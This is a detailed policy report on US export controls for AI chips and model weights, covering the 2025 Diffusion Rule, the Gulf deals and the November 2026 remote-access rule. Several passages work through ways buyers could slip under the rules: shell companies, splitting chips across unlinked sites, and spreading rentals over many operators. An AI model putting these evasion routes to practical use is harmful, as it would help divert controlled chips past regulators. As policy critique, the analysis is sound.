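In January 2025 BIS closed that gap with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence worldwide for every chip above the strictest performance threshold and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It then exempted or limited buyers according to where they and their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

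The most trusted group contained the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company from this group could buy any number of chips for use within the group, but it had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough computing power to train a frontier model. Once its purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, it had to show BIS the certificate.

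Nothing changed for D:5 and Macau, where BIS already presumed denial.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which took in Singapore, Malaysia, India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf monarchies. For these countries BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached a cap of 790 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap in H100s was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

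The cap was a total for the three years from 2025 to 2027, and once a country had used it up, BIS would refuse further applications. A government that gave the US suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent, to about 100,000 H100s.

BIS planned to stop counting chips towards a country's cap if the country no longer had them "due to factors such as loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". That is sensible for broken chips, but a country that lost track of chips would also have gained room under its cap for new ones.

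Small buyers could avoid the cap altogether. Each company in the middle group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap. To deter abuse, BIS treated all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, excluded sales through distributors and required a certificate from the buyer for its files. But a shell company costs very little compared with 1,700 H100s, which cost something like $40 million or more. Ten unrelated shells with the same false certificate could have received 17,000 chips a year.

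### Two kinds of validated end user

The rule's best-known limit, 50,000 chips per country, applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. Vetted companies had separate, much larger allowances because the rule split the 2024 data-centre programme in two.

A universal validated end user had to be from a country in the most trusted group, as the big American cloud companies are. A single authorisation let it build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, as long as it kept no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the trusted group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

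A company from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau could become a national validated end user, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build data centres. Each company had a separate limit in each country, which rose over time.

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
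| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures are for the total number of chips installed rather than yearly purchases. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips going to either kind of validated end user would not count against the country's cap. A country with three national validated end users could therefore have hosted nearly a million H100s in 2027, on top of the 50,000 allowed for everyone else.

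### What a vetted data centre had to do

In exchange for the larger allowances, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out 19 paragraphs of duties, many stricter than the 2024 versions. Some dealt with Chinese influence. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties, including joint research, to the military and military-intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict. They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and to report Chinese shareholders and lenders, except for very small stakes in some listed companies.

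The company also had to account for every advanced chip twice a year, site by site, including those lost, broken or resold. It had to plan secure transport with approved carriers, report any theft within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that outsiders could verify. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would show that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. One brief item required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", presumably including seizure by the host government.

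The data centres had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required server rooms without windows, and either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Former employees of the Chinese government or armed forces could not enter unescorted.

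A validated company also needed permission to train a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) in a middle-group country, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company from outside the trusted group. It could run finished models in middle-group countries for any customer not barred by other rules.

### A company that wants 60,000 H100s

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia, with no Chinese owners, had wanted 60,000 H100s under this rule. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips would total about 950 million TPP.

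The small-order exemption would have been useless, since at 1,700 chips a year the company would have needed more than 35 years.

With ordinary licences, the company could have received at most 49,900 chips, and only if nobody else in Malaysia had applied first. If the Malaysian government had given assurances and obtained the full increase, the order would have fitted but taken 60 per cent of the country's allowance for three years. The company would also have needed a firm purchase order with each application and, in most cases, would have had to complete the shipment within a year of approval.

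BIS had designed national validated status for such a buyer. The order would have exceeded the limit for the second quarter of 2025, 949.5 million TPP, by about 27 chips, so the company would have had to wait until July. After that, the obstacle would have been the conditions, which required it to rebuild or fit out its site to the American standard, give BIS a list of its customers and replace any advanced Chinese networking equipment. BIS's guidelines also called for an arrangement between the two governments, and the company could lose its status if either government cancelled the arrangement.

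Alternatively, an American cloud company could have owned and run the chips, with the Malaysian company providing the land, the building and the electricity. To put 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia under the 7 per cent limit, the American company would have needed at least 857,000 worldwide (60,000 ÷ 0.07), and with that total the project would have used up its entire allowance for Malaysia. A company with 660,000, roughly what xAI had at the end of 2025, could have put only about 46,000 there.

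Finally, the Malaysian company could have tried to build in Germany. It would still have needed a licence, because the exemption for the trusted group excluded companies headquartered outside it. The text was unclear about whether the company was likely to get one, as one paragraph presumed approval for chips going to Germany and the next applied a cap to companies from countries like Malaysia.

So the rule allowed a project of this size, but made it depend either on two governments and an American security audit or on handing the most valuable part of the business to an American company.

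### Why limit honest buyers?

BIS gave two main reasons, and they support different kinds of limit.

One was diversion. BIS argued that any export of advanced chips adds some risk of theft or diversion, even to a vetted buyer in an allied country with good export controls. A cap helps here because it works even when officials cannot tell who is lying. They might have believed the false documents that Company-1 allegedly used in the Super Micro case, but under a national cap of 50,000 they could not have licensed the roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to that case. To get more, Company-1 would have had to seek validated status and submit to inspections. BIS also hoped that low caps would push companies to do that.

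The other reason was to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and other low-risk places. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, said the country must not "offshore this critical technology". BIS set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It thought this delay would also give researchers time to understand the risks of each generation before it spread.

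The second reason applies even if no chips are diverted. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could account for all of its million chips and still train a frontier model beyond the reach of American law, and the Emirati government could later change sides. Only this reason can explain why American companies had to keep half their computing power in the US, since that limit also restricted what they could build in Britain or Japan. It is also harder to justify to a host country, which can accept that it should stop smuggling but has less reason to accept that its own companies must stay a year behind.

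### The objections, and the decision not to enforce

Industry attacked the rule before it was published. Nvidia and Oracle said that it would hurt American sales and innovation without making anyone safer. Microsoft had more to gain from the universal status, but still asked the Trump administration to remove the caps. It said that customers in middle-group countries could no longer count on getting American technology and would look to China. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, supported the rule but wanted the exemption for small orders reduced, because smugglers could exploit it. European officials and other governments objected to being ranked.

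On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to replace it.

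The complaint about status was fair. BIS had two general criteria for the trusted group but did not publish an assessment of each country, so Poland, a NATO member, could not know what it would have to do to join Germany in that group. The claim that the caps would have left the middle group short of chips is weaker, because the allowances for validated companies were large. Whether those allowances worked would have depended on how quickly BIS could vet applicants, which was never tested.

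The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after the announcement, but in practice BIS went back to the licence requirements of October 2023, which covered the three D groups and Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Some exporters apparently thought that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had lapsed too, and BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to correct them. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the guidance confirmed that Chinese-owned companies in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE were still covered.

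The imaginary company in Malaysia could therefore buy its 60,000 H100s without a licence, an audit or a report to BIS. The same company in Saudi Arabia would still have needed a licence. The looser regime set the fewest requirements for buyers in some of the South-East Asian countries through which, according to prosecutors and researchers, most of the known diversion had passed.

### The Gulf deals

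Licences were still necessary in the Gulf, and the Trump administration used them to bargain. During the president's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI. The agreement centred on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, built by G42, an Emirati AI company. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE committed to bring its security rules closer to American ones, guard against diversion, and invest on a matching scale in data centres in the United States.

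These quantities far exceeded the Diffusion Rule's caps. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip has at least twice the computing power of an H100, so 500,000 a year would equal at least a million H100s, or at least 20 times the three-year cap for a middle-group country.

The first approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of the newer Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company's full allowance is equivalent to more than 70,000 H100s. Humain had announced a first order of 18,000 chips in May, as part of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years. Much less is public about deliveries than about these permissions and plans. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE and licences for 60,400 more.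 By TPP, the 21,500 A100s equal about 6,800 H100s.

The UAE then obtained much better terms. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it from group D:4 to the trusted group A:5, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). This would normally have ended the licence requirement for all buyers there without a Chinese parent, but BIS kept the requirement and lifted it only for named recipients. Access to AI chips therefore depends on being an approved entity, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasises.

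Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies do not. Some American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify, including Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42 and its affiliate Core42 were the only Emirati companies approved at the start (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*). Other companies can apply, and BIS will judge each case by American security interests and the applicant's compliance record.

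Under an unusual condition of the approval, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status, which gives them unrestricted access. This might do more for enforcement than another set of written promises, because US courts and regulators can reach an American company more easily. It would also mean that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is no longer Emirati, at least in law.

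BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's export controls. It called the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. But it also gave reasons unrelated to chips, including more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the chips as a reward for that help.

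*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports the worry that G42, which can now buy the most advanced processors without limit, could rent their computing power to China. The rule kept the EAR's general restrictions on certain users and uses, but these did not yet clearly cover renting, which BIS addressed only in November.

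The other concern is about motives. BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it. None of this proves that the investment influenced the rule, but outsiders can't rule it out because BIS mentioned MGX in only one sentence and didn't explain its decision.

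Nvidia executive Ruth Berry told Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, that as of October 2026 the war with Iran had not changed the company's plans for the region. But the Gulf states have tied themselves closely to Nvidia, and *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how turmoil at the company in November put their projects in doubt.

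### Promoting exports, and the missing replacement

Alongside these deals, the administration began to promote AI exports directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, including licensing requirements. The programme reflects the administration's fear that foreign data centres will run on non-American technology, a reversal of the Biden administration's concern that too much American computing power would end up abroad.

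BIS was slow to produce the replacement it had promised. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft that would have required licences for Malaysia and Thailand, with temporary relief for companies from the United States and some friendly countries. A broader draft circulated in early 2026. According to press reports, it would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, with a light review for small orders and tougher conditions for larger projects. For the largest, of around 200,000 chips or more, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew this draft in March 2026. Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft covered almost every country and sorted orders by size, but it would have replaced the fixed cap with a negotiation.

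### General rules or separate bargains?

The two approaches differ less than their supporters suggest. The Diffusion Rule left plenty to negotiate, since a government could seek a doubled cap and its companies needed an arrangement with Washington to get national validated status. The UAE's deal ended up as a published rule with a list of names.

A general rule prevents diversion better than terms set for a single country, because smugglers can move. Strict terms in Abu Dhabi don't stop a front company in Kuala Lumpur from diverting chips, while a worldwide licence requirement at least gives BIS a record of who is buying. General rules also let companies plan. A data-centre company could use the Diffusion Rule's table to see how many chips it could install in any quarter up to 2027, though that was of little use once the next administration dropped the rule after four months.

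The US can get more from each host by bargaining than by applying a general rule. The UAE accepted terms that no general rule would have contained, such as turning its main AI company into an American one. Officials can also match the conditions to the country, whereas the Diffusion Rule gave India and Malta the same cap of 50,000 chips. But a bargain reflects everything the two sides want from each other. If a country can get chips by helping in a war or investing in the United States, the number it gets is no longer evidence of how well it guards them, and countries with little to offer may get none, however careful they are.

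The Diffusion Rule's requirements for inventories, inspections and customer lists did the most to prevent diversion, and they did not depend on the caps. BIS could have kept these requirements for every large data centre while negotiating quantities country by country. Instead, it left the whole rule unenforced from May 2025 until November 2026.

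## What does the November 2026 rule require of data centres and five named countries?

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, a Chinese AI company could use powerful American chips outside China without smuggling them. It could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, which US rules allowed, or have a Malaysian subsidiary buy them. Buying through a subsidiary required a licence, but odd wording in the rules had left some sellers unsure whether it did. BIS clarified the requirement in May 2026 and restricted renting in November.

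### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

In 2023 BIS put the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies in a section of the EAR that deals with particular buyers and uses. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to another section, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. So when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, a seller who read the text closely could conclude that the control on Chinese-owned buyers of those chips no longer applied either.

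The doubt arose only in countries where buyers did not already need a licence. Every buyer in Saudi Arabia needed one, including subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In Singapore, Malaysia or Germany, the only reason to require one was that the subsidiary's parent was Chinese.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require data-centre operators acting in good faith to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

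On this reading, any unlicensed sale of these chips to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore since May 2025 was a breach, unless an exception applied. The guidance refers companies that want to report their own breaches to the procedure for doing so. BIS's interpretation makes sense as policy, since officials can hardly have meant to exempt Chinese subsidiaries while keeping the controls on China itself. But BIS took more than a year to publish this interpretation, and in that time cautious sellers may well have turned down orders that other sellers filled.

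The guidance did nothing about renting. A Chinese subsidiary that could not buy 1,000 H100s could still rent 1,000 from the company next door.

### Why renting was legal

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long understood an export to mean hardware or downloadable software leaving the country. A customer who sends data to a remote server and gets results back receives no hardware or downloadable software.

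For AI, this distinction matters little in practice. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can copy the finished weights to Beijing, just as if it had owned the chips. Renting has advantages over smuggling, because the chips come in a large, properly linked cluster with the manufacturer's support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

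Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this arrangement, and for good reasons. One possible reason is that a data centre operator can cut off a Chinese customer's access, but nobody can recall servers that are already in China.

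### The control on data centres

BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, before the public has commented on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

BIS kept the control on the chips themselves rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. This applies in every foreign country, including close allies. It also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean middleman rents the chips and passes the access on to a company in Shenzhen.

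Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million TPP. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so an operator can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. Newer chips use up the allowance faster: 380 Blackwell chips would be enough to exceed it. If BIS leaves the threshold alone, the number of chips below it will shrink with every generation.

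This is a low threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 757 H100s more than four years at their theoretical top speed, and two or three times as long in practice. A run one-tenth that size would take about five months in theory and perhaps a year in practice. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model, improve an existing one or serve a fair number of users, but not to compete at the frontier from a single site. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large, at 26.9 million TPP a year.

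A data-centre company could try to stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese firm 500 H100s at a site in Johor and 300 at another near Kuala Lumpur. The 500 chips have a TPP of 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000, and the 300 have 4,749,600. Each site is well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is 12,665,600, about 5.5 per cent above the threshold.

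| Chips rented to the Chinese firm | TPP that counts | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 and 300 at sites with no link | 7.9 million and 4.7 million, separately | No |
| 500 and 300 at linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 and 257 at linked sites | just under 12 million | No |

The operator could avoid the control by taking back 43 chips, or by running the sites as separate businesses with separate networks. Separating the networks would make the chips less useful for training one model on all 800, but would have little effect on a customer who only wants to answer users' requests.

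How to count several Chinese customers is less clear. If two unrelated firms each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each is below the threshold but together they exceed it. In introducing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, but the word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them together. A careful operator would assume that the combined total counts. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from everyone else's, and suggests the threshold and the method of adding up as subjects for comments to BIS.

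### New customers, old customers and exceptions

What the Malaysian operator has to do depends on when it took on the Chinese firm.

If the operator is buying the 800 chips now and the seller knows about the planned lease, the seller needs a licence before delivery. If the operator installed the chips in 2025 for an Australian customer and wants to lease them to the Chinese firm in 2027, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, although the chips don't move. The operator itself then needs the licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export.

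If the operator was already serving the Chinese firm before the rule came out, it has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters more to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years than to one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to H200 sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A subsidiary in Malaysia therefore has a better chance, in principle, of renting 1,000 H200s than of buying them. The difference is defensible if BIS uses licences to require things that a data centre operator can do and a chip seller cannot, such as keeping records of use or cutting off a customer that breaks the terms.

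The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to apply, because it depends on how the chips are used rather than on who the customer is. A Chinese shopping platform might rent 5,000 chips to choose products for its users. The same chips can train a language model overnight, and an operator that does not inspect its customers' work would know only that the chips were busy. The companies that run the largest recommenders often develop other kinds of AI too, though BIS may be right that recommenders themselves pose no comparable threat.

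Some companies reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries in the rule. It also says that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

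### Five countries where almost every buyer needs a licence

The rule's other main requirement applies whoever the customers are. Since 19 November 2026 a seller has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them to a new owner there. Shipments already on their way did not need one if they arrived by 21 December and met certain conditions. In 2025 the imaginary Malaysian company from the previous section could buy 60,000 H100s without telling BIS. Now its supplier needs a licence even if all the company's customers are Malaysian hospitals.

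BIS's only stated reason for choosing the five countries is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The known evidence of that risk is strongest for Malaysia, where it comes from Megaspeed's data centres, the servers in the Singapore fraud cases and the $3.2 billion gap in the country's trade figures with China. The Aperia Group and Megaspeed were both based in Singapore. Thailand is presumably on the list because of Company-1, if Bloomberg's sources identified it correctly.

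Nanos and colleagues offer evidence from trade statistics for both Indonesia and Malaysia. To tell AI servers from ordinary ones, they divided the total value of the servers by their number and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much.

This is better evidence than the total value alone, but legal sales could explain some of it. Chinese customs records list goods by where they were made, so an H200 server assembled in Malaysia, shipped to the United States and then sent to China with a licence could appear as an expensive Malaysian server. How much this matters depends on how many H200s the US has let through.

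Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because it plays no part in the Super Micro, Aperia or Megaspeed cases. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, or it may expect smugglers to move there. Japan is not on the list, although traders told the Financial Times that merchants there were sending servers to Hong Kong. There are reasons to treat Japan differently, since it is a close ally with strict export controls of its own, but they are unrelated to where smugglers have been seen.

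Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier meets reporting duties. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must wait for one. The data-centre control still applies if the American company rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese firm.

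The case for the exemption is that American courts and regulators can reach an American parent company. That holds for a large, publicly traded cloud company with buildings and staff, but the argument is much weaker for a firm that a smuggler recently registered with a rented office as its American headquarters. Monthly reports would help only if somebody reads them and compares the firm's chips with its space and electricity.

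The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS needs a power like this because smugglers could switch to a country that isn't listed. But a government that wants to attract data centres cannot tell from the phrase "higher-than-normal risk" what would put its country on the list or take it off. Poland made a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule's country groups.

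A less noticeable change affects chips that companies design themselves. A company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip could, with enough skill and money, pay a foundry such as TSMC to make something similar. Foundries and chip-packaging firms must therefore presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise using one of several approved methods. BIS no longer allows some of those methods for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. This change may cause more trouble for a chip designer in Singapore than the rest of the rule.

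The rule also restored the older licence requirements for the three D groups to the text and removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### What sellers know, and what buyers can hide

The data-centre control depends on companies knowing who will use the chips, and it shares the weakness of every rule that depends on knowledge. A server maker that sells to a new cloud company in India may not know who will rent the chips, and the cloud company may not know yet either. If a Chinese customer appears a year later, the Indian company must apply for a licence and could lose the contract, so BIS is again relying on the party with the least reason to come forward.

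BIS requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly and indirectly owns them. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious signs. Proving this awareness is harder, especially when the person and the records are in another country.

The five-country requirement avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the seller knows. In Malaysia, BIS will see most large orders before the chips arrive and can ask who the customers are. In India, it will generally hear about an order only if somebody in the chain knows enough to apply and is honest enough to do so. If Chinese customers move to countries outside the five, the control will depend more and more on the weaker, knowledge-based requirement.

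Even an honest operator can find it difficult to establish who owns a customer. The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a firm that registers in the Cayman Islands and runs its business from Hangzhou is covered. A start-up whose Chinese founders really have moved to Singapore with their management probably isn't. A company with a small office in Singapore, a Chinese investor holding 40 per cent and most of its engineers in Beijing falls between these two cases. An operator can ask for a register of shareholders, but it has no power to find out whether one of them is acting for somebody else.

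A Chinese company can also split its order. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000 chips, and no operator would be above the threshold or know about the other nine. It could not easily use them all for a single training run, because data moves far more slowly between distant sites than inside one building. But it could run finished models on them, or run ten experiments at once. If the company joined the sites with its own software, they might well count as linked data centres, but none of the operators would know. To catch this, someone would have to compare customer lists across companies and countries.

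These gaps matter less for large training clusters, because a company that wants 25,000 chips in one place needs a big, well-known operator, and such an operator has to keep buying from Nvidia. The rule will probably work best against the kind of data centre the Wall Street Journal described, and worst against many small leases.

### Past leases, and who wrote the rule

Morrison Foerster objects to BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies remotely in the past, calling these assertions "significant but contestable". For 17 years companies had an opinion from BIS that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, and many presumably relied on it when they signed leases. If officials now treat some of those arrangements as breaches, operators could be penalised for business they had good reason to think was lawful.

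The 90-day deadline is also hard to fit with the EAR, which require licences for exports, reexports and transfers. When a data centre goes on serving the same customer with the same chips, nothing moves and the use stays the same, so it is hard to say which transaction needs the licence. That may be why BIS threatens future restrictions and does not mention fines. BIS has wide discretion over what it allows a company to buy next, however a court might rule on an earlier lease.

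The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff on security matters. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported on the rule before the administration had finished it.

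Who wrote the rule doesn't affect its legal validity, since the Commerce Department issued it, but it could affect how well the rule works. BIS officials will have to explain what "linked" means, decide licence applications and bring enforcement cases, and they may not know what the drafters meant. They may also care less about a rule they did not write. But a rule backed by the White House is less likely to be dropped, as the Diffusion Rule was, at least under this president.

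### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS restricted renting only through its controls on chip exports, so the rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Nvidia's sale of chips to a site in Texas is not an export, and under BIS's old interpretation, neither is supplying the site's computing power to a customer in Beijing. It would be strange to stop a Malaysian company from renting 800 chips to a Chinese firm while letting an American company rent 8,000 to the same firm.

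The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of items subject to the EAR through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The law firm says the bill passed the House of Representatives partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's legal authority. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing it would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, much as banks do.

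The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. An operator challenging the rule could argue that Congress gave BIS authority over goods and technology but not services, and that BIS took this view in 2009. BIS could reply that it is still controlling goods, based on how they are used. A statute that named remote access would settle most of this dispute.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The sponsors of the Senate version are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. To become law, the bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Shortly after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this bill or something like it would move forward because the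 strongest opponent of chip restrictions had gone. Huang was back within two weeks, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among legislation to come. If the Senate has not acted when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and the House will have to start again.

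## Can model weights and access to models be controlled in the same way?

Chip controls aim to stop China from training and running powerful AI models. But a buyer can skip the training by obtaining a copy of a finished model's weights or by using the model over the internet. US officials have tried to control both through the export rules they use for chips.

### Why weights are harder to guard than chips

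A model with a trillion weights, each an 8-bit number, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Over a 10-gigabit connection, it would cross a border in about 13 minutes (8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds), and customs officers would see nothing. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it could see that some were missing, but a company can't detect leaked weights this way because it still has all of them.

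A leak also greatly reduces the number of chips the recipient needs. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, but two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory (80 gigabytes per chip) to hold the trillion-weight model and can run it for a modest number of users. A Chinese company could smuggle in two servers, or rent 16 chips in Malaysia, far fewer than the 758 that would trigger the November 2026 rule. One theft can therefore undo much of what the chip controls achieve, at least until that model is out of date.

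The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in the AI Diffusion Rule that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can. Developers build in these safeguards to stop the model from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon.

### Classification 4E091

The Diffusion Rule added model weights to the US control list under the classification 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the number of training operations to estimate capability because research had shown that the two tend to rise together. It did not control models trained with fewer operations because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

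An American company could keep its weights in its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided the site was secure. A Malaysian company that wanted its own copy needed a licence, and BIS would presume denial. The rule was much less strict about chips. The same Malaysian company could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and BIS would presume approval for more, up to the national cap. BIS reasoned that even a single diversion of weights could do extreme harm and would be very hard to contain.

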